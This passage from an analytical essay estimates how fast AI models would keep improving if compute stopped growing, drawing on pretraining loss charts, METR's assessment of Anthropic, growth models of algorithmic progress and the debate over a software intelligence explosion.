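It is much less certain how much effective compute this improvement represents. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is zero, and about 130 times if it is 0.5. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the exponent comes from small models and different text. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so the gain also can't be divided between training compute and better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. There, a new model that only used more compute would lie further along the old curve, while one trained with a better method would lie below it.

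### Why loss stood still and then fell

The flat stretch is puzzling at first sight. If pretraining efficiency had tripled every year, it would have risen about 20× in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which should have removed about a quarter of the reducible loss at constant compute. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between the two models.

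Pretraining methods may still have been improving. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o, so for much of this time the company wasn't putting new methods into a new base model. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. Mowshowitz notes that its loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. The early part of the 2026 improvement was therefore catch-up with GPT-4.5, and only the later models improved on the best loss OpenAI had already reached.

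One explanation that fits this history comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who says in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's chart bends at almost the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and scaled up quickly on chips it already had. By outside estimates, long training runs usually take three to four months, so OpenAI could have completed one or more larger runs in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

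gw does not claim to know that this is right, only that it is the hypothesis other explanations have to beat. It does seem the best starting point. Pachocki's own forecast is compatible with it, since he writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't think the 2026 improvement was that avalanche.

If gw is right, the slope since February 2026 badly overstates what OpenAI could gain each year at flat compute, because part of the fall in loss came from larger runs and the rest came from several years of results arriving in one. The average over the whole period is then a better guide. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to late 2026, when loss reached 0.76, it fell by about 0.04 a year. That is roughly a quarter of the recent rate, and it still includes the effect of extra compute.

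The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, which would hide some progress in 2024 and make the later acceleration look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the test set is small. The test also consists of code, so a developer who puts more code into the training mix could lower this loss without improving the model equally at everything else.

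### Capability scores did not follow the loss

OpenAI's overall scores did not jump, although one might expect them to if base models started improving seven times as fast. The table uses index scores from Epoch AI, except for GPT-6 Astra, whose score comes from Epoch AI's report of 16 September 2026. The last column is a new calculation.

| OpenAI model | Date | Base model | ECI | Points a year since previous row |
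|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Loss close to GPT-4's | 147.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Loss close to GPT-4's | 155.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Loss falling fast | 158.6 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Loss falling fast | 166 | 14 |

OpenAI's scores rose by about 15 points a year while its base models were not improving, and at about the same rate once they were improving rapidly. Each score is uncertain by two points or more, which is enough to obscure a moderate change in pace but not a sevenfold one.

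METR staff have proposed that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, while a benchmark also rewards a model that can reason for thousands of tokens before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

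*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Although pretraining was effectively frozen between the two models, post-training compute grew. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from o1 to o3 alone at more than tenfold.

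The two routes to improvement seem to have alternated. OpenAI first got more out of an unchanged base model, then improved the base. A freeze on pretraining compute alone would therefore have slowed OpenAI very little in 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's falling loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic sees this as a weakness of any limit based on loss, since labs would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning instead. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

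A freeze on all compute would have prevented much more of this improvement, since reinforcement learning and inference compute were growing together, as Epoch AI notes. It is disputed whether growth in inference compute was the main cause. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the claim in its title. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. If costs grow more slowly than task length, rising inference spending can't explain all of the improvement.

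### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a lab's pace of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

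The published evidence for faster improvement comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also close to saturation.

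METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is the most important finding for projections at flat compute. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025.

But training compute kept growing, although METR found that its growth did not speed up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes only that the result counts against the extreme view that extra research effort barely helps unless compute growth accelerates with it. The result doesn't test the milder view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also doesn't test whether many of the new methods would have helped much less if training runs had stayed the same size.

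The evidence needed to go further is missing. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR's judgement deserves some weight because it saw data that the public hasn't, but outsiders cannot check it.

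In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if training compute grows at its old rate and the overall rate of progress doubles, efficiency must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. With the usual starting figures of 5× a year for compute and 3× for efficiency, doubling the rate of progress would require efficiency to improve about 45× a year.

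That is higher than every central estimate from released models except Scher's weighted mean for catch-up. Either Anthropic's methods improved extremely fast, or a steady rise in AECI does not correspond to steady growth in effective compute. The second possibility seems at least as likely. The index depends on which benchmarks people build and which skills developers train for, and a lab can gain many points by training directly for the tasks in those benchmarks.

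### A jump, a delayed speed-up or more experiments

METR's data allow several explanations, and they have very different implications for flat compute.

Anthropic might have made a single jump in capability with its Mythos models, a separate and more capable line than its Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that data on public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the first Mythos model to affect research raises the figure to 1.69. If this fit is right, some of the doubling came from a jump that Anthropic might not repeat.

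The Opus line has risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. dprkay suspects that Anthropic can now distil Mythos into Opus, which would make part of the apparent acceleration a catch-up gain. This is only a partial explanation, because the newest Opus model is close to the Mythos trend.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer argues that there is little new to explain. The writer compares each lab's best models over time and finds that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, so the frontier as a whole has not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with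 OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because they weren't good enough yet.

Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation has to be about the scale of reinforcement learning rather than its first use. It is compatible with METR's finding on compute because reinforcement learning started from a small base, so Anthropic could have multiplied it many times without making its total training compute grow faster. METR had data on reinforcement learning compute and would probably have noticed such an increase. But it does say that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, and Anthropic redacted the details. As dprkay points out, one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation appears in METR's report only as a redacted non-AI factor.

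Nostalgebraist's account explains the lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers included, and OpenAI's steady 15 points a year, better than a general acceleration caused by AI does. It explains less well METR's belief that AI is the main reason the faster pace has *lasted*. METR's reasons for that belief are redacted, so public evidence can't settle the dispute.

If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up would add little to progress at flat compute. dprkay guesses that reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. A lab in that position would have used up its best chance to improve its models by reallocating compute.

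Experiment compute is a third candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour alone, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles R&D compute, the factor is 2. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share falls below half.

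Tadepalli's argument is weak in that it infers the growth in R&D compute from the incentive, but the inference is plausible. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and more revenue means more money for compute. Growth in R&D compute is also consistent with METR's statement that training compute did not grow faster, because a lab can expand its experiments without enlarging its training runs. Davidson makes the same exception for hiring and experiment compute.

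Holding R&D compute at its current level would not immediately undo this gain. Anthropic would keep the experiments it already runs, but couldn't expand them further as AI increased the supply of research labour.

### Google DeepMind's gains in 2025

Google DeepMind's best models improved at a similar pace to OpenAI's in 2025. Epoch AI scores Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) at 144.6 and Gemini 3 Pro (November) at 153.1, a gain of about 13 points a year, compared with OpenAI's 15. DeepMind's rate is based on only two scores, each uncertain by about two points, so the difference between the labs is too small to be meaningful. The scores also end just as Anthropic's progress sped up, so they don't show whether DeepMind's did too. They also don't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

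### What pace flat compute would leave

METR's estimate can be turned into a projection with a few assumptions. Suppose training compute has kept growing at its old rate and still contributes as much progress each year as before. Freezing it then removes that contribution and nothing else:

remaining pace = speed-up − compute's share of the earlier pace.

The earlier pace is set to 1. Compute, growing 5× a year, accounted for 59% of that pace if efficiency grew 3× a year, or 41% if efficiency grew 10× a year, which is Ho's guess.

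| Speed-up since October 2025 | Remaining pace if efficiency had been growing 3× | If efficiency had been growing 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 71% | 89% |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 81% | 99% |
| 1.63 (after removing a jump) | 104% | 122% |
| 1.9 (METR's AECI estimate) | 131% | 149% |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 241% | 259% |

Taken at face value, the central estimate means that Anthropic could stop increasing training compute today and still improve its models faster than it did before October 2025. These percentages are closer to an upper limit than a best guess. They are based on the assumptions that new methods would be just as valuable if training runs never got bigger, and that every gain not due to growing training compute would continue, including gains from more experiments, more inference and a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning.

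If the speed-up came entirely from scaling reasoning training, and that scaling ended with the freeze, the remaining pace would fall back to 41% or 59%, the same figures that follow from the quoted rates alone. Deducting copying and gains that depend on scale would lower these figures further. The recent record therefore raises the top of the plausible range a good deal but gives no new reason to raise the bottom.

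The evidence is strongest for the case where only the largest training run stops growing. OpenAI's best models improved through 2025 at about the pace they have kept since, with pretraining loss nearly unchanged, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less total training compute. In this case, a lab with as many unused post-training methods as OpenAI had could probably keep most of its pace for a year or so. No lab has yet shown what happens when those methods run out and compute for experiments and inference is also fixed.

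## Growth models of AI research when compute stops growing

No lab has stopped increasing its compute for experiments, so the effect of stopping has to be estimated with a model. The most useful is the one Whitfill and colleagues built to forecast time horizon under slower compute growth. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so freezing all research compute has a different effect from freezing only the size of the largest training run. They estimate how long a slowdown would delay particular time horizons, but don't work out the effect of a complete freeze.

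### From compute growth to time horizon

The model has two equations. Y is time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is the efficiency multiplier:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second, which economists have long used to model innovation, gives the speed at which efficiency (A) improves. λ measures how much extra experiment compute (E) raises that speed. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the speed. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. As efficiency improves, A^β grows, so a lab needs ever more experiment compute to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

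If experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency growth settles at the rate where E^λ and A^β rise together:

growth in efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experiment compute

Time horizon grows at a multiple, γ, of the growth in effective compute, which is the growth in training compute plus the growth in efficiency. If training and experiment compute grow equally fast, both parts are proportional to compute growth, and

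growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute.

Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of time horizon, as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over that period. They reconstructed OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, partly guessing which chips the money bought.

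The assumption that only experiment compute drives discovery has some indirect support. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that in chess engines and two kinds of mathematical solver, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. The article speculates that this is because hardware drives algorithmic progress, either because some methods only become useful at scale or because researchers need compute to test ideas. If algorithms came purely from theoretical insight, the similar contributions would be an odd coincidence. Whitfill and colleagues model only the testing of ideas, so their equations leave out the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

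### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on log scales. Better methods should move the line up without changing its slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in size. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores.

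A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%. A curve that flattens as compute grows explained 97.2%.

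The estimated slope is about 0.454, so doubling the time horizon takes roughly 4.6 times as much effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families and other models would also predict a straight line. The flattening matters a lot for their forecasts, in which effective compute grows by many orders of magnitude. It would matter less in a freeze, because effective compute would grow much more slowly.

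The assumption of steady growth has held up less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR data in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. By January 2026, according to METR (2026), horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper, doubling every three and a half months. In the model, horizons can grow faster only if compute does too. But METR later found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. This suggests that something else contributed, possibly inference compute, which the model leaves out.

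### Freezing experiment compute

The proportional rule doesn't apply to a complete freeze in compute. It describes efficiency growth only after that growth has settled, and settling takes only months when experiment compute is growing several-fold a year. With zero compute growth, the rule implies that progress stops at once, but the equation for efficiency gives a gradual slowdown. The derivation and figures below are new and use only that equation.

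If E is constant, efficiency follows dA/dt = k × A^(1−β), where k is a constant. Multiplying both sides by β × A^(β−1) shows that A^β rises by the same amount, βk, every year. Let g be the growth rate of efficiency at the moment of the freeze, which equals k ÷ A(0)^β. Then

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β).

Growth changes from exponential to polynomial. If β is exactly 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

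Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. If λ is 1, β is about 1.05. If efficiency was growing 3× a year before the freeze, g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

| Years after the freeze | Gain during that year | Total gain | Total on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1× | 2.1× | 3× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 3.1× | 9× |
| 3 | 1.3× | 4.1× | 27× |
| 5 | 1.2× | 6.2× | 243× |
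| 10 | 1.1× | 11× | 59,000× |

On a log scale, efficiency grows at 66% of its old rate in the first year and 16% in the fifth, averaging 33% over the five years. Any figure for the share of growth that survives this kind of freeze therefore has to be given with the period it covers.

The result is sensitive to λ, which the estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β doesn't determine. If labs run many experiments that duplicate one another, λ is below 1 and they lose less when experiment compute stops growing. With λ at 0.5 and the same ratio, the five-year gain is 13×. The ratio is also uncertain. Tadepalli lists published estimates of the returns to software research, with central values from about 0.8 to 4. Using those for λ ÷ β, with λ at 1, gives five-year gains from 5× to 32×. Most of those estimates use other measures of research input, so they are only a rough guide, but even the highest gives far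 less than 243×.

Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can test more ideas every year. The estimate of 0.95 already reflects this effect, because it comes from comparing growth in efficiency with growth in physical compute and staff, and past experiments were also needing less compute as algorithms improved.

### Adding researchers

Labs could also hire more people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace experiment compute with a combination of compute and research labour, L:

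research input = E^(1−α) × L^α

They set α at 0.67 and have staff growing 1.6× a year. With those values, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so labour hardly changes their forecasts. It matters more in a freeze, because it is then the only input still growing. Efficiency growth settles at

(λ ÷ β) × α × growth in staff = 0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.30,

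or about 1.35× a year. This too is a new calculation. It amounts to 27% of the usual 3× a year on a log scale. If the number of staff is also constant, the percentage gain falls towards zero as before.

The figure of 1.35× may be too high, because 0.67 seems to be the weight for compute rather than labour. Tadepalli, citing the same earlier work, says compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. Labour's weight would then be 0.33, and the steady gain only 1.16× a year. However, Tadepalli also estimates that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3× a year since late 2022, well above 1.6×. The table shows what each combination implies, again with λ at 1 and efficiency initially growing 3× a year.

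| Labour's weight (α) | Staff growth a year | Steady gain a year | Total gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Falls towards none | 6× |
| 0.33 | 1.6× | 1.16× | 9× |
| 0.33 | 2.3× | 1.3× | 12× |
| 0.67 | 1.6× | 1.35× | 13× |
| 0.67 | 2.3× | 1.7× | 28× |

The rows with a weight of 0.33 are more credible. The fastest hiring rate in the table, 2.3× a year, can't last, because it would take a lab from 5,000 employees to more than 300,000 in five years. Whitfill and colleagues also note that the same investment pays for compute and staff. If compute stopped growing because the money ran out, hiring would probably slow too. A legal cap on compute might have the opposite effect, since labs would have money left over for researchers.

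### Freezing only the largest training run

In the model, if only the largest training run stops growing, efficiency keeps improving at its old rate and only the contribution of training compute disappears. The next table compares five years under each assumption. This new calculation starts from the usual growth rates of 5× a year for compute and 3× a year for efficiency, and uses the slope of 0.454 to convert effective compute into time horizon. It does not include staff numbers.

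| What stops growing | Effective compute after five years | Time horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 760,000× | 470× |
| The largest training run | 243× | 12× |
| All research compute | 6× | 2.3× |

An AI that could complete one-day tasks at the start would progress to tasks that take about twelve days in the second case, but just over two days in the third.

In the second case, progress continues at 41% of its former pace, the same figure as in the simple calculation that adds compute growth to efficiency growth. (The pace is 49% with the paper's λ ÷ β of 0.95, assuming training and experiment compute had grown equally fast.) The simple calculation therefore assumes, usually implicitly, that experiment compute keeps growing. So does Tadepalli's estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizon (range 31% to 71%), because it uses figures from Whitfill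 and colleagues, in whose model software progress itself depends on ever more experiments.

Freezing only the largest run might even speed up research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the possibility that what researchers need is experiments close to the size of the best models. The relevant input is then

frontier-scale experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute.

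If a lab's research compute and its largest training run grow equally fast, the number of experiments it can run at a fixed fraction of the largest run's size stays the same each year. If the largest run stops growing while research compute grows 5× a year, the lab can run five times as many each year as the year before. Researchers would also no longer have to check whether each method still works in a larger model. Whether this makes up for the lost growth in training compute depends on how much the extra experiments help, which nobody has measured.

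A lab with a fixed amount of compute could raise its effective compute by giving a larger share to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to these runs. Moving to an even split would make the final runs five times as large and cut experiments by 44%. In the model, again with λ at 1, efficiency would then improve 3.9× over five years instead of 6.2×. Effective compute would rise about 20× in total, three times as much as with the old split. Most of that rise comes from the immediate fivefold increase in the size of final runs, which a lab can obtain only once and which a cap on the size of training runs would rule out.

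### Catch-up gains in the model

The model has only one efficiency multiplier, A, so it can't separate catch-up gains from frontier gains. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This definition measures catch-up, but their baseline model, like Whitfill and colleagues', uses A to predict new capabilities.

Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of algorithmic progress avoids part of this problem. They take the growth of time horizon among the models in METR's data, divide it by the slope from the Llama and Qwen test to get the growth in effective compute, and subtract the growth in training compute, which leaves about 3.5× a year. Because METR mostly tests leading models, this figure is closer to a frontier rate than to the rate at which the cost of an old capability falls. But it also includes gains from longer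 reasoning and from growing training runs, which might not continue if training compute stopped growing.

The deductions for copying and scale dependence therefore have to come from outside the model, but they don't change the proportional slowdown. The ratio λ ÷ β is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. If the true frontier gain is smaller than 3× a year, this ratio is smaller by the same proportion, and β is larger. The product βg stays the same, so five years of frozen experiment compute still leave 33% of the gain on a log scale, whatever its size.

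For example, Patel and Han's rate of 1.57× a year for small models would compound to 9.5× over five years. If experiment compute is also frozen, discovery slows and the five-year gain is 2.1×, which on a log scale is about 14% of the gain from the usual 3× a year. Ignoring this slowdown would overstate the gain more than fourfold, even after correcting for catch-up.

### If labour can replace compute

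The combination of compute and labour in the appendix assumes a particular degree of flexibility between the two. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour that a firm chooses when their relative price changes by 1%. The appendix formula corresponds to a σ of 1. Other values give very different results when experiment compute is frozen and staff numbers grow:

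- If σ is above 1, labour can eventually do nearly all the work. With staff growing 1.6× a year, efficiency growth settles at about 1.56× a year.
- If σ is below 1, fixed experiment compute limits research however many people a lab hires, and the percentage gain falls towards zero.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they measured how strongly the labs shifted from labour to compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means the two are easy to substitute for each other. When they counted frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

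Neither estimate is reliable, because both rest on 27 observations, headcounts that include non-research staff, and guesses about which chips each lab used. Whitfill and Wu also assume that research compute is a third of training compute for every lab and year, whereas in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments use nine times as much compute as final runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiment result in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

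That result is also hard to reconcile with the history of algorithmic progress. A constant ratio means the number of frontier-scale experiments never grew. If labour can't replace them, total research input didn't grow either, yet efficiency kept rising several-fold a year. In that case, ideas can't have been getting harder to find, and freezing all compute would leave the rate of progress unchanged. Taken literally, the estimate therefore doesn't support the prediction that efficiency growth would fade, even though it seems to make compute the tightest bottleneck.

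In a later note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as possible reasons an acceleration might fade, but say that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them.

If only humans do the research, the choice of σ makes a limited difference, because labs can't multiply their staff for long. It matters far more if AI systems do the research, because better algorithms would then let the same chips supply more labour. The main version of the model assumes this doesn't happen, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecasts apply only until such a feedback loop takes hold.

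## Whether AI researchers could keep progress going on fixed hardware

In the growth model, progress slows sharply when research compute is frozen, partly because a lab can't keep multiplying its human staff. AI systems that do research could remove that limit, because a lab could run thousands of them on chips it already owns, and more or smarter ones as algorithms improve. This possibility is the main objection to a low projection for flat compute, because even a correct account of past frontier gains describes a period when humans did nearly all the research.

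Cunningham and colleagues don't think automating all research would necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. It wouldn't be enough if ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers, or if research runs short of something else, such as experiments. They disagree with I. J. Good, whom they quote, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Forecasters usually call an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

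### The threshold at r = 1

The debate centres on the returns to research, r. If doubling all the research effort spent so far doubles algorithmic efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour is proportional to efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour available for the next one. If r is 2, total research effort must grow by a factor of 1.4 to produce the next doubling, which takes less time than the last because the workforce has doubled. If r is 0.5, total effort must grow fourfold, so the next doubling takes longer even with twice the labour. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes six months.

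| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 3 months |
| Fifth | 8 years | 1.5 months |
| First ten together (about 1,000×) | 510 years | 20 months |

At exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. Above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, here about 20.5 months. That can't happen, so the model must break down at some point, and much of the dispute is about how soon.

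The threshold determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not how fast it is at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the threshold as a reproduction number of 1, where the number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, if research is very productive for other reasons. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

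The simple model also assumes that efficiency gains turn into labour one for one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that this is exactly true for gains in running models, but true for gains in training them only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute. A lab that distils its best model into one that needs less compute to run can run more AI researchers, though not smarter ones. Catch-up gains such as distillation could therefore add labour to the search for methods that advance the frontier, even if they can't advance it directly.

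### Why the quoted rate matters twice

Nobody has observed r directly. Analysts estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI after late 2022, with growth rates in natural logarithms. Compute grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, and compute had a weight of 0.67:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.95.

The 1.1 in the numerator comes from the usual efficiency gain of 3× a year. A higher quoted rate raises a flat-compute projection both by increasing the starting pace and by making a self-sustaining loop look more likely. With the other inputs unchanged, 10× a year gives an r of 2.0, while Patel and Han's 1.57× for small models gives 0.39. The threshold for a self-sustaining loop is about 3.2× a year.

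The inputs are nearly as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill also tried counting research papers, and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all with wide error bars. Neither measure captures ideas that come from outside. For example, language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If academic research has grown more slowly than the labs, counting it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. Recent data are likely to have the opposite problem and overstate r. If AI already does part of the research, dividing today's faster efficiency growth by the growth in human staff and chips attributes AI's work to the humans.

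Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI weighs the two main corrections to the numerator. Ho thinks 3× a year is too low and 10× is closer, which would raise r several-fold. But Ho knows of no model of the explosion that counts growing training compute as a source of software progress. If much of the measured gain came from running a few scale-dependent methods on ever larger budgets, research effort contributed less to it, and r should be lower. The net effect is unclear. Ho ended up thinking an explosion less likely than before, though not ruled out, and put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Better data adds further uncertainty, because AI researchers might be able to build better training environments without larger training runs.

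A rough calculation suggests that scale dependence alone could determine whether AI researchers could keep progress going on fixed hardware. With Ho and Whitfill's inputs, Forethought's 7-month doubling time for growing compute implies an r of 1.03, while its 13-month doubling time at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP implies 0.56. The periods behind these figures don't match, and Davidson prefers a comparison with last year's methods, which would give a smaller correction.

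Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely if each level of compute has its own pool of useful methods, as Forethought suggests. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many methods that don't help at 10²⁷ FLOP. Forethought's analogy is that organising 10,000 people well achieves more than organising ten people well.

This argument widens the range of estimates more than it raises the central one, because the pool of unexplored methods could also turn out to be small. But it makes the date of a freeze important. Only a few labs can afford experiments near the scale of today's largest runs, and they have had little time to run them. The methods that work only at this scale are therefore probably the least explored, and AI researchers would start with them.

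### How far labour can replace experiments

All these values of r rest on the assumption that adding labour alone works as well as adding labour and compute together. Machine learning is an experimental field, and a lab with fixed hardware can't simply run more experiments to match its larger workforce. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

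Ho and Whitfill consider a case where labour has a weight of one-third and compute two-thirds. Doubling labour alone is then worth a third as much, on a log scale, as doubling both, so r ÷ 3 has to exceed 1, rather than r. All their estimates fall below the threshold after this correction. With their OpenAI inputs, efficiency would have to improve about 33× a year to reach it, instead of 3.2×. If labour can't replace experiments at all beyond some point, the explosion fails whatever the value of r.

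In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied to the bottleneck argument. Economists who study other industries mostly find an elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital below 1. If the same were true of research, fixed compute would limit its speed however much labour was added. With equal weights for labour and compute, Davidson calculates that a σ of 0.71, close to an estimate for US manufacturing, caps research at about 6 times today's pace. The table also shows the speed at intermediate amounts of labour, calculated from Davidson's formula with compute held fixed.

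| σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Maximum |
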